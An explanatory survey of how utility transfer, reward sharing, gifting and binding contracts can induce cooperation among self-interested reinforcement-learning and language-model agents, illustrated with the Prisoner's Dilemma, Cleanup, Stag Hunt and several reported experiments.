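# Contracts, reputation and utility transfer as ways to make language-model agents cooperate

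## Why do self-interested agents fail to cooperate, and why does this matter for language models?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, yet all of them would do better if all cooperated. For example, each crew in a shared fishery profits from another day's catch, but if every crew keeps fishing, the fish run out. Economists and biologists have long studied such situations in humans and animals. Computer scientists have also studied them in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs train in one simulated world and each adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward. Researchers in that field have developed ways to get agents to cooperate while remaining selfish, including payments between agents, binding contracts and reputations.

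These remedies now have to work for language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model reads a situation as text and chooses what to do. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes an ecosystem where such agents buy services from one another, share resources and negotiate agreements. The agents come from different providers and serve users with different goals, and the platform's designer may have little control over what they pursue. If each agent does the best it can for its own user, free-riding and exploitation can follow even when every agent works as intended.

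### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest social dilemma has two players. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use, the game looks like this (the first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
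| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is strictly dominant because it earns more whatever the other player does. Both players reason this way and defect, so each earns 1 instead of the 2 they would each have earned if both had cooperated.

Defecting gains exactly 1 in either case because the table above is a donation game with 1 added to every payoff. In a donation game, each player can give up 1 so that the other receives 2, and a player who defects keeps the 1. If both give, each nets 1; if neither gives, each nets 0; if only one gives, the giver nets −1 and the other player nets 2. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change how the actions compare, so the two games pose the same problem.

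A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches to defection raises their payoff from 2 to 3. The definition covers only stability, so an equilibrium can be a bad outcome for every player.

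Nash equilibrium also allows some implausible plans. Suppose the game has a second stage in which the players see each other's choice and each may pay 1 to take 3 from the other. Both plan to cooperate and to punish a partner who defects. Neither gains by abandoning this plan, because a defector would collect 3 and then lose it. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the threat to punish isn't believable. After a defection, the cheated player holds 0, punishing would reduce that to −1, and there is no later round in which the player could benefit from having punished. A selfish player wouldn't punish, and a selfish partner would foresee that. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the players never reach when they follow those strategies. In this game,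 that means both players defect and neither punishes.

### Cleanup, and games that unfold over time

Most interactions worth worrying about take many steps, and what agents do now changes what they can do later. A Markov game describes this. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, define it by a set of states, a starting state, the actions open to each agent, a rule giving the odds of the next state from the current state and everyone's joint action, a reward for each agent at each step, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from a state s is the discounted reward it can expect when everyone follows their policies:

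Vᵢ(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ], starting from s₀ = s.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its value at the starting state by changing only its own policy. The equilibrium is subgame perfect if this is true at every state.

The standard example is Cleanup, a game that *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail. Five agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. The apples grow in a field, at a rate that depends on how much waste is in a separate body of water, which later papers call a river. The growth rate falls linearly as waste builds up, and past a certain level no apples grow. Every episode starts just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the water. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps an agent away from the apples, so each agent does better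 by staying in the field as long as others clean.

Cooperating in Cleanup takes several steps rather than a single action. An agent that sees only a small window of the grid has to learn to leave the field, find the waste and remove it, while the other agents are learning too. Hughes and colleagues checked that the game is a dilemma by training some agents that could not clean alongside others with an incentive to clean, then comparing the rewards of cleaners and free-riders. Ordinary selfish learners failed to reach good outcomes for the group. Besides the temptation to free-ride, they faced a delay between cleaning and its benefits. The drawback of cleaning is immediate, while the apples come later and go to whoever stands nearest.

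### How each kind of agent arrives at an action

The learners in that experiment were neural networks that turn an observation into a probability for each action. At first they act more or less at random. A second part of the network estimates how much reward to expect. When an action turns out better than the estimate, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make that action more likely in similar situations, and when it turns out worse, the algorithm makes it less likely. Christoffersen and colleagues ran this training for 10 million steps in their more complex games. The agent never needs to read the rules, because it learns through these reward-driven adjustments. Redirecting the reward therefore changes what the agent learns.

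A language-model agent usually plays with fixed weights. It receives a description of the game and generates text, from which a surrounding program extracts the choice. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, for example, Li and Shirado (2025) told models that they and a partner each had 100 points, which they could either keep or give to the other, who would receive double. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma above with every payoff multiplied by 100. The model's weights stay the same whether it earns 0 points or 300. The payoffs can affect its choice only as text in the prompt, alongside the rest of the prompt and the model's training.

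Even a language model's objective is given as text, if it is given at all. Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its own points, while Li and Shirado state no aim and tell the model that preferable strategies, trust and future interaction are uncertain. Using text has a practical advantage, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, because a language model can read any rules that someone can write down, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent must be built for one particular set. It also means that a language model is selfish only as far as its instructions and habits make it so.

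### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Those habits often leaned towards generosity in models from 2024 and early 2025. Li and Shirado tested each model on their Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times, and also on a four-player public goods game. In the public goods game, each player either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among the four. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, but if all four contribute, each ends with 200. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which generate many intermediate steps before answering.

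| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperated, of 100 | Public goods: cooperated, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation falls in every row, but by different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated to begin with, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation barely fell. Li and Shirado's first experiment tested only GPT-4o and varied how much it reasoned before answering. In the public goods game, it cooperated about 60% less often when asked to reason in five or six steps. With fifteen steps it cooperated 33% of the time, compared with 96% when it answered immediately. In one trial, the model's last reasoning step was to ensure its self-interest, an aim the prompt had not mentioned.

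By the dominance argument, defection is the best choice in a single encounter with a stranger, so the reasoning models may simply have understood the game. But when the game repeats, defection lowers the group's earnings. Li and Shirado put models in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds to expect. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 did better than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, and GPT-4o cooperated less in response. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and ended below 50%.

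In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents punish one another. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. At the start of every round, each agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens, and could spend a token to add 1 to another member's payoff or subtract 3 from it. If all seven agents joined this group and contributed fully, each would earn 52 tokens a round, against 40 if they all contributed nothing. Punishing uses up the punisher's own tokens, which creates a second dilemma because each agent would rather somebody else did it.

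All four models without built-in reasoning contributed more on average than any of the five reasoning configurations. One of the four, Llama-3.3-70B, averaged 18.7 tokens, about the same as the 18.3 of human players in the experiment that inspired the design. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 5.4 and gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of cases. Within o3-mini, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run. At high effort, o3-mini also earned just 37 tokens a round, less than if everyone had free-ridden, probably because its agents spent so much on punishing each other.

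Neither study can safely be read as a measure of how cooperative a given model is in general, because the rules of a game and their wording seem to matter at least as much as reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 defected 97 times out of 100 in Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma but contributed 14 of 20 tokens in the other study. GPT-4o was generous in Li and Shirado's games, but in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) it cooperated 0% of the time in a repeated public goods game with punishment. When the agents could exchange non-binding messages, they coordinated perfectly.

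Later results further weaken the link between reasoning and defection. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models told to maximise their own points almost always defect in one-off dilemmas, with reasoning switched on or off. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models withheld help even when they lost nothing by helping. In an analysis of 8,807 of the agents' private notes, explicit strategic choices, such as treating information as something to trade, explained this more than misunderstanding did.

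The older models, however, may have behaved as they did partly because they misunderstood the games. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on a "harmony game", in which cooperating pays best whatever the other player does. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost uniformly, which the earlier generation had failed to do. In a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, these newer models adjusted to their partner's strategy and reputation, and some systematically defected in the last round. They seem to respond to their situation rather than free-ride regardless of it, and changing the rules can only make agents cooperate if they respond in this way.

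### Asking the agents to be nice

The easiest fix is to prompt the model to cooperate. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) gave GPT-3.5 fifteen roles, from a "selfless philanthropist" to a "ruthless equities trader", and varied incidental features of the wording to produce 450 simulated participants. Each participant played six-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against scripted partners. On average, altruistic roles cooperated in 67% of rounds and cooperative ones in 62%, compared with 56% for neutral prompts, 41% for selfish roles and 34% for competitive ones. The groups ranked in the same order when participants instead decided how much money to share with a partner.

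So a sentence of instruction does shift behaviour, without any added mechanism. But in these figures, competitive roles lowered cooperation by twice as much as altruistic roles raised it. Altruistic participants can also be exploited. With the newest of the three versions of GPT-3.5, they kept cooperating at rates of 75% or more even with uncooperative partners.

Tewolde and colleagues object that the method relies on every user or provider choosing to apply it. This can't be assumed in an open system, and the payoffs give users a reason not to apply it. If a user deletes the instruction and their agent defects instead of cooperating, the user gains 1 per encounter whatever other users do. The people who write the prompts therefore face the dilemma that the agents faced before. Training has a similar problem. Hughes and colleagues improved results in Cleanup by penalising agents for earning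 more than the others, but this worked only when enough of the group had the penalty.

### Changing the game instead

Utility transfer, contracts and reputation leave each agent's objective alone and alter what serves it.

Utility transfer moves payoff from one player to another. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma must give half of their earnings to the other, both end with 1.5 when only one defects, and each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

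A contract attaches payments to actions, and it binds the players only because they accepted it beforehand. In Christoffersen and colleagues' example, a player who defects owes the other player 1.5. This gives the same payoffs as the half shares, and either player can still choose to defect and pay.

Reputation does not change the payoffs of the current round, but it lets partners who have never met a player learn how it has behaved. A defector still earns 3 in that round, but if later partners defect in response to its record, it earns 1 in each of those rounds instead of the 2 that a player in good standing would earn.

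## What does moving reward between learning agents achieve?

A reinforcement-learning agent does more of whatever has earned it reward, so another agent that can add to that reward can influence what it learns. Researchers have built this into games in several ways. With gifting, an agent decides at every step whether to give away some reward. With a learned incentive function, an agent rewards others for particular actions and adjusts the amounts according to how the rewards change the recipients' behaviour. With reward sharing, agents agree before play starts to give away a fixed fraction of everything they earn.

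### Gifts at each step

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a gifting action to Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples worth 1 each. Apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. Agents can fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. The gifting action fires a second beam, which splits a gift of 1 equally among the other agents in range. Agents have to learn for themselves when giving is worthwhile.

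Lupu and Precup compared three ways of funding the gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, a giver loses 1 reward each time it gives. Under the fixed budget, each agent starts the episode with a budget of 40 that it can only give away. Under the replenishable budget, an agent gains 1 to give away for every two apples it collects. Zero-sum gifts leave the total reward unchanged, whereas gifts from a budget add to it without reducing the giver's reward.

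For the first 1,000 training episodes, all the groups did about equally well. Then the agents without gifting began taking so much that they stripped the patches, and their returns collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500. Returns in both budgeted groups collapsed just as badly and for as long. The zero-sum group had a brief dip and reached its best performance at around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

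Gifting therefore helped only when the giver gave up some of its own reward, but generosity may not have been the reason. Every group eventually stopped overharvesting because its agents fired on one another until few enough remained active for the apples to keep growing. The zero-sum group fought more in the early episodes and reached that point sooner. Agents also couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't return a gift to its sender.

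### Why gifts leave the equilibria alone

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that zero-sum gifts cannot change the pure-strategy equilibria of a game that is played once. (In a pure strategy, a player picks one action rather than randomising.) Suppose each of N players chooses an amount g to give away along with its ordinary action. Player i then receives

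μᵢ(s) − gᵢ + (1/(N−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼ,

where μᵢ(s) is its payoff without any gifts. The last term depends only on what the others choose. Whatever they do, player i gains exactly gᵢ by giving nothing and leaving its ordinary action as it was. Giving nothing therefore strictly dominates every positive gift, and no equilibrium contains one. Without gifts, the payoffs are those of the original game, so the equilibria are too. In the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium.

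The proof no longer applies once players can respond to gifts. In a repeated game, a player might cooperate only as long as the gifts keep coming, and Wang and colleagues note that this can create new equilibria. Harvest lasts 1,000 steps, so their result doesn't settle what gifting can do there.

Even in a one-off game, if there is more than one equilibrium, gifting can affect which one learners reach. In Stag Hunt, two players each choose to hunt or forage. Foraging earns 1 whatever the other player does. Hunting earns 2 if both hunt, but a player who hunts alone loses 6 in the standard version. The game has two equilibria, one where both players hunt and one where both forage. If the other player hunts with probability p, hunting earns 2p − 6(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 1 only when p is above 7/8. Agents that start out acting at random are far below this threshold, so they usually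 learn to forage. The starting points from which learning leads to a given equilibrium are called its basin of attraction, and here foraging has by far the larger one.

Wang and colleagues trained pairs of agents from 1,024 random starting points in each version of the game, with and without the option to give a gift of 10. The second column below follows from the payoffs.

| Reward for hunting alone | Hunting pays if the partner hunts more than | Runs ending in joint hunting, without gifting | With gifting |
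|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% of the time | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifting helped when hunting alone was heavily penalized. When the penalty was mildest, gifting did slight harm, possibly because the extra actions made exploration harder. About four in five runs still ended in foraging. The gain was also smaller in larger groups. With four players, joint hunting rose only from 5.1% to 7.4%.

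Wang and colleagues' explanation is that gifts make hunting less risky early in training. An agent that hunts alone but receives a gift gets 4 instead of −6, so it has less reason to stop hunting. This can't be the whole explanation, because the partner's gift arrives whether the recipient hunts or forages and on average raises the value of both equally. In their mathematical model, where each agent follows the exact gradient of its average reward, the gifts it receives cancel out. Gifting still has an effect in that model because giving reduces the giver's own reward. As an agent learns to stop giving, it shifts towards its two gift-free actions, and the shift favours whichever of them it already takes more often. An agent that starts out hunting somewhat more often than it forages can therefore settle on hunting before the losses from hunting alone discourage it.

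### Learning what to pay for

In games with many steps, a giver may also never learn that its gifts benefit it, because reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode. The giver loses reward immediately, but the gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many training updates, usually several episodes later.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed an agent, LIO, that takes the recipient's learning into account. It has a policy, which chooses its actions, and a separate incentive function. The incentive function is a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and what the others have just done, and puts out a reward for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

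1. The agents play an episode. Each receives its reward from the environment plus whatever the others' incentive functions award it.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase that combined reward.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environment reward in the second episode, minus a charge for the incentives it gave in the first.

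The adjustment in step 4 uses the chain rule. Let ηᵢ be the parameters of agent i's incentive function, θ̂ⱼ the parameters of agent j's updated policy, and Jᵢ agent i's environment reward in the second episode. Then, leaving aside the charge,

∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ) · (∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ).

The first factor is how much a slightly different incentive would have changed what agent j learned. The second is how much that change would have affected agent i's reward.

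Yang and colleagues use the running example's Prisoner's Dilemma with 3 subtracted from every payoff. An agent becomes more likely to cooperate whenever the incentive it receives for cooperating exceeds the one for defecting by more than 1, the amount it gives up by cooperating. Its cooperation gives the other agent 2 more, so every update by that other agent raises the incentive it offers for cooperating and lowers the one for defecting. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents therefore end up cooperating, and their 20 training runs came close to this. When they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected while rewarding its partner for cooperating. With the running example's payoffs, such a pair receives 3 in total, compared with 4 if both cooperate.

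They also built Escape Room, a game in which the agents have to divide the work. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent gives up 1 to pull a lever, so the best possible total for two agents is 9. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals because nobody pulled the lever. Learners with a simple give-reward action solved the game in some runs and failed in others, while LIO agents reliably came close to 9. In a three-player version where two agents must pull the lever, LIO agents also came close to the maximum of 8.

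In Cleanup, where someone has to clean the river before apples grow, one LIO agent became a cleaner while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Together they collected nearly as many apples as a centrally controlled system trained to maximise the total. But the behaviour the harvester rewarded changed during training. When Yang and colleagues tested it with scripted partners, it at first gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and it no longer needed to distinguish the two. Another partner could have collected those rewards without cleaning anything.

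### Who pays for the incentives?

When a LIO agent rewards another, the recipient's reward goes up but the reward that trains the giver's policy doesn't go down. The giver loses only the charge in step 4. Yang and colleagues set the weight of that charge to 1 in Escape Room, 0.0001 in Cleanup and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Cleanup, an agent could therefore give a partner up to 2 per step, twice the value of an apple, for a charge of at most 0.0002.

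Yang and colleagues argue that the charge belongs to the incentive function because the policy doesn't determine what the agent gives. They also found that too high a charge pushed the incentives to zero before the agents could learn what incentives could achieve. The free incentives don't inflate the results, which count only rewards from the environment, but they do make the problem easier. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that LIO's rewards are not deducted from the giver's own and so alter the original game. Outside money can end any Prisoner's Dilemma, since a sponsor who pays each player more than 1 for cooperating makes cooperation dominant. LIO shows that agents can learn whom to reward and for what, but it leaves open whether they would do so with their own earnings.

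In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents could fund incentives from their own rewards. A payment of slightly more than 1 is enough to secure cooperation worth 2 to the payer, and if both agents pay each other, the payments cancel and each ends up with 2. But once its partner has cooperated, a selfish agent would rather keep the payment, which is why contracts bind the payer in advance. In Cleanup, a harvester would have to give up part of the reward it gets from collecting apples, and an experiment where incentives take almost nothing from the giver can't show whether the harvester would learn to do so.

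Kong and colleagues' method, LASE, lets agents give only from what they have earned. Each agent estimates how much more it gained from a co-player's action than it would have from the co-player's alternatives. The larger the difference, the larger the share of its reward it gives to that co-player. In their mathematical analysis of two-player Prisoner's Dilemmas, LASE agents settle on cooperating more than half the time, while LIO agents reach full cooperation using incentives that don't come out of the giver's reward. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the source of the incentives may not explain the whole gap.

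A budget limits how much reward an agent can create, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to give carefully, because the agent can't keep what it doesn't give away. Lupu and Precup also warn that if budgets are large, gifts could distract agents from the game's own rewards. They compare the fixed budget to incentives that a government offers companies to change their behaviour. The comparison fits agents with different owners, because if reward stands for money, someone has to fund the budget or LIO's incentives, whereas zero-sum transfers need no outside funding.

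### Sharing a fixed fraction of all reward

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, replace the many decisions about giving with a single commitment. Before the game, every agent agrees to keep a share s of whatever it earns and to divide the rest equally among the others. In the running example, this gives the following payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
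|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 3 − 3s, 3s |
| **Defect** | 3s, 3 − 3s | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3s. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 3 − 3s and defecting earns 1. Cooperating is better in both cases exactly when s is below 2/3, so cooperation is dominant when each player gives away more than a third of its reward.

The same reasoning works for any donation game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b. A player that keeps a share s bears only sc of the cost and gets back (1 − s)b of the benefit. It does better by cooperating when (1 − s)b > sc, or

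s < b/(b + c).

Willis and colleagues call this limit the self-interest level of the game. A high level means agents need only a small stake in one another's success for cooperation to be in their interest. In their example, the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, so the level is 3/4. Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't change the level. In the last round, players have no future to consider, so they act as they would in a single game, and the same then holds for each earlier round.

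Sharing rewards can encourage cooperation in a way that one-off gifts cannot, because the amount a player receives depends on what it does. If it cooperates, the other player earns more and returns part of the gain. Committing to share also prevents either player from withholding what it owes afterwards.

A player can even gain by sharing when the other doesn't. Suppose only the first player in the running example commits to giving away 55% of its reward. The second player now does better by cooperating, because it gets back 1.10 of the 2 it creates for the first, more than the 1 it gives up. The first player still defects, so it earns 3 and keeps 1.35, while the second receives 1.65. Both get more than the 1 they would each get from mutual defection.

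In larger groups, each player has to give away more. If a player's cooperation benefits all N − 1 others equally, the limit falls to b/(b + (N − 1)c). With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the limit is 1/2 for three players and 1/4 for seven. Each player holds only a small stake in each of the others, so it recovers little of the benefit it creates. Equal sharing is wasteful if each player's cooperation helps just one neighbour, because most of the shared reward goes to players who have no effect on the giver. Willis and colleagues show that if players share only with the players who affect their payoff, the limit stays at b/(b + c) however large the group. They find the best pattern of transfers by linear programming, but the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of players.

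Players may still refuse to sign the agreement. In the game of Chicken, a player does best by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects. In Willis and colleagues' version, a player who expects the other to cooperate even without an agreement can earn 4 by defecting, but only 3 under the agreement.

Instead of fixing the shares in advance, Schmid, Kölle and Matheis, in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023), let agents trade stakes in one another's rewards while they learn to play. The agents learned to cooperate by using these stakes in both the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup. An agent that owns part of the harvesters' reward gets more reward when it clears waste, which directly signals that cleaning is useful. Trading requires agents to work out what a stake is worth, and Schmid and colleagues leave open whether they can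 always find a stable allocation.

### Estimating the threshold in longer games

A game such as Cleanup has no payoff table that gives b and c, and agents can cooperate to different degrees. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the threshold by training agents. They start with one agent and add others one at a time until the group is complete. Each agent learns only from its own reward, so the agents become skilled but selfish. The researchers then lower s in steps, train for another 9,000 episodes at each step, and record the group's total reward. The estimated threshold is the largest s at which this total is not statistically worse than the best total they found. Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder, because reward sharing has to change habits the agents have already learned.

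They applied this to three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. Commons Harvest has seven agents and patches of apples that they can exhaust, as in Harvest. Clean Up is a seven-agent version of Cleanup. The averages over five runs were:

| Share each agent keeps | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
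| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level at between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The agents therefore have to give away roughly 70 to 75% of their reward. Even an agent that keeps 0.25 of its reward gives each of the other six 0.125, so it still values its own apple twice as much as any one co-player's. If the group shared all rewards equally, each agent would keep only 0.14 of its own.

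The Commons Harvest result is fairly clear, because the total nearly doubles between 0.33 and 0.29. The Clean Up estimate is less certain, because Willis and colleagues rejected 0.29 with a p-value of 0.06, using a cut-off of 0.1. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, they would have accepted 0.29 and placed the level one step higher.

In recordings from Clean Up before sharing, three agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left to collect apples as soon as they appeared, and went back to cleaning only when apples stopped growing. After training with sharing, one of the three cleaned full-time. It harvested no apples and got its reward from its share of what the others collected, much like the cleaner that LIO agents produced with incentives.

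Sharing reward doesn't fix every failure to cooperate. In Commons Harvest, even the best groups of seven earned less than a single agent playing alone, because the agents struggled to coordinate. In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly reduced the total reward. Five agents choose among four kinds of mushroom, including red ones, which give 1 to whoever eats them, and green ones, which give 2 split among all five. Willis and colleagues found that even a selfish agent does better by eating green mushrooms, so the game isn't the social dilemma it appears to be. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones later profits when others eat them too. Agents that trained in the full group from the start didn't learn this because the benefit came so much later, and changing their incentives couldn't solve that learning problem.

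The threshold also depends on how training starts. When Willis and colleagues started instead with agents that had only played alone, groups learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their own reward than the estimated threshold, though they learned more slowly. The estimate can therefore overstate how much these learners need to share, whereas the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma follows exactly from the payoffs.

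### What the transfers take for granted

All of these schemes treat one unit of reward as worth the same to everyone. Willis and colleagues state that reward sharing requires this. The condition holds in a simulation because the designer writes every reward on the same scale. It is harder to guarantee for agents whose owners want different things, such as speed for one and privacy for another, unless they pay each other in money.

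The schemes need different amounts of information. A gifting agent only has to give away some of its own reward. Reward sharing needs an accurate record of what every agent earns, since an agent that could hide half its income would keep a larger share than it agreed to. LIO needs the most information, because in its basic form each agent has direct access to the others' parameters. Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which agents estimate one another's policies, but the agents still have to know what the others observe and earn, and that they learn by reinforcement. This version also solved Escape Room, but more slowly. Recipients in LIO cannot refuse an incentive, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using incentives to exploit them.

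Finally, the recipient has to learn to change its behaviour in response to reward. LIO depends on this most directly, because the first factor in its chain-rule gradient is the effect of an incentive on the recipient's next training update. A language-model agent with fixed weights makes no such update.

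## How do binding contracts make cooperation the selfish choice?

Gifting fails in a one-off dilemma because a selfish player would choose to keep its money. A contract removes that choice because the players agree on the payments before they act, and once they have all signed, each payment is made automatically according to what they do.

Christoffersen and colleagues define a formal contract as a function θ. For every state of the game and every combination of actions, θ specifies an amount that each agent receives on top of its ordinary reward, or pays if the amount is negative. It also specifies what each agent receives or pays for signing. The amounts always add up to zero, so a contract moves reward between agents without creating any. In symbols,

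θ : (S × A) ∪ {acc} → ℝᴺ, with θ₁ + … + θ_N = 0,

where S is the set of states, A the set of joint actions, N the number of agents and acc the moment when everyone accepts.

Signing adds two steps to the start of the game. One agent proposes a contract from a permitted set, and then every agent accepts or rejects it. If they all accept, they make the signing payments and play the original game with the contract in force throughout. If any agent refuses, they play without it. The contract changes what each action earns but doesn't forbid any action, so agents can't break it.

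Some earlier contracts in multi-agent reinforcement learning committed agents to particular actions rather than to payments. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that nobody would sign such a contract in Cleanup, because the agent who committed to cleaning would lose out. With payments, a harvester can offer a fixed amount for each polluted square that another agent cleans, which is worthwhile if the extra apples bring in more than the harvester pays. The payment comes out of the harvester's own reward, whereas LIO agents could pay their cleaners at almost no cost.

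### A fine for defecting

If each defector pays the other player a fine of 1.5, the running example has the payoffs below. When both defect, the fines cancel.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating now earns 0.5 more than defecting, so it is strictly dominant. Any fine above 1, the gain from defecting, would have this effect. A much larger fine would cost the players nothing extra, since neither ends up paying it.

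Both players also have a reason to sign. If both accept the contract, each earns 2. If either refuses, they play the original game, where both defect and earn 1. Failing to sign a good contract can still be a Nash equilibrium, because if one player plans to reject every contract, the other has no reason to propose a good one, and neither can gain by changing plans alone. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes this outcome because a selfish player offered 2 instead of 1 would accept, so the plan to reject every contract is not credible.

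### Why every equilibrium is optimal

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that adding contracts to any Markov game makes every subgame-perfect equilibrium jointly optimal, provided that the agents observe everything and the set of permitted contracts is rich enough. Jointly optimal means that no other way of playing gives the agents a higher total value. This is a stronger result than the existence of one good equilibrium, because it rules out worse equilibria that selfish agents could settle into.

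For the proof, let W* be the highest total value the agents can reach together. Let Vⱼ be agent j's fallback, the value it gets if the agents sign no contract. In the running example, W* is 4 and each player's fallback is 1.

1. **The most the proposer can get.** Payments add up to zero, so no contract can give the agents more than W* in total. Each of the other agents will veto a contract that leaves it with less than its fallback. The proposer, agent i, can therefore get at most W* − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Vⱼ. In the running example, this is 4 − 1 = 3.
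2. **A contract that reaches this limit.** The proposer chooses a jointly optimal way of playing and attaches a fine to every departure from it, large enough that nobody departs. It then sets the signing payments so that each of the others keeps exactly its fallback. In the running example, it combines the fine of 1.5 with a signing payment of 1 from the other player. Both then cooperate, and they end with 3 and 1.
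3. **Why the others accept.** A player who gets 1 either way is indifferent and might refuse. But the proposer could ask for a signing payment of 0.9, which the other player would strictly prefer to accept, or for 0.99, or 0.999. If the other player accepted all of these and refused only at exactly 1, the proposer could always improve on its offer and would have no best one. In an equilibrium every player is doing the best it can, so no equilibrium contains such a refusal.
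4. **Why play is optimal.** In equilibrium, then, the proposer gets 3. Since the other player won't accept less than 1, this is possible only if the total is 4, and the total is 4 only if both players cooperate.

### Who gets the gains?

By the same argument, the proposer takes the whole surplus. Cooperation adds 2 to the players' total, but the other player ends up no better off than if both had defected. The imbalance grows with the size of the group. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Christoffersen and colleagues use for larger groups, n agents earn n each if they all cooperate and 1 each if they all defect. Eight agents can therefore earn 64 in total, of which the proposer could take 57 and leave the other seven with 1 each.

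Christoffersen and colleagues consider this unimportant in some settings, such as a fleet of robots that has to coordinate on locations, but clearly unfair in others. When agents act for different people, whoever controls the right to propose also controls who profits from cooperation. Choosing the proposer at random would give both players in the running example an average payoff of 2, but one would still end up with 3 and the other with 1.

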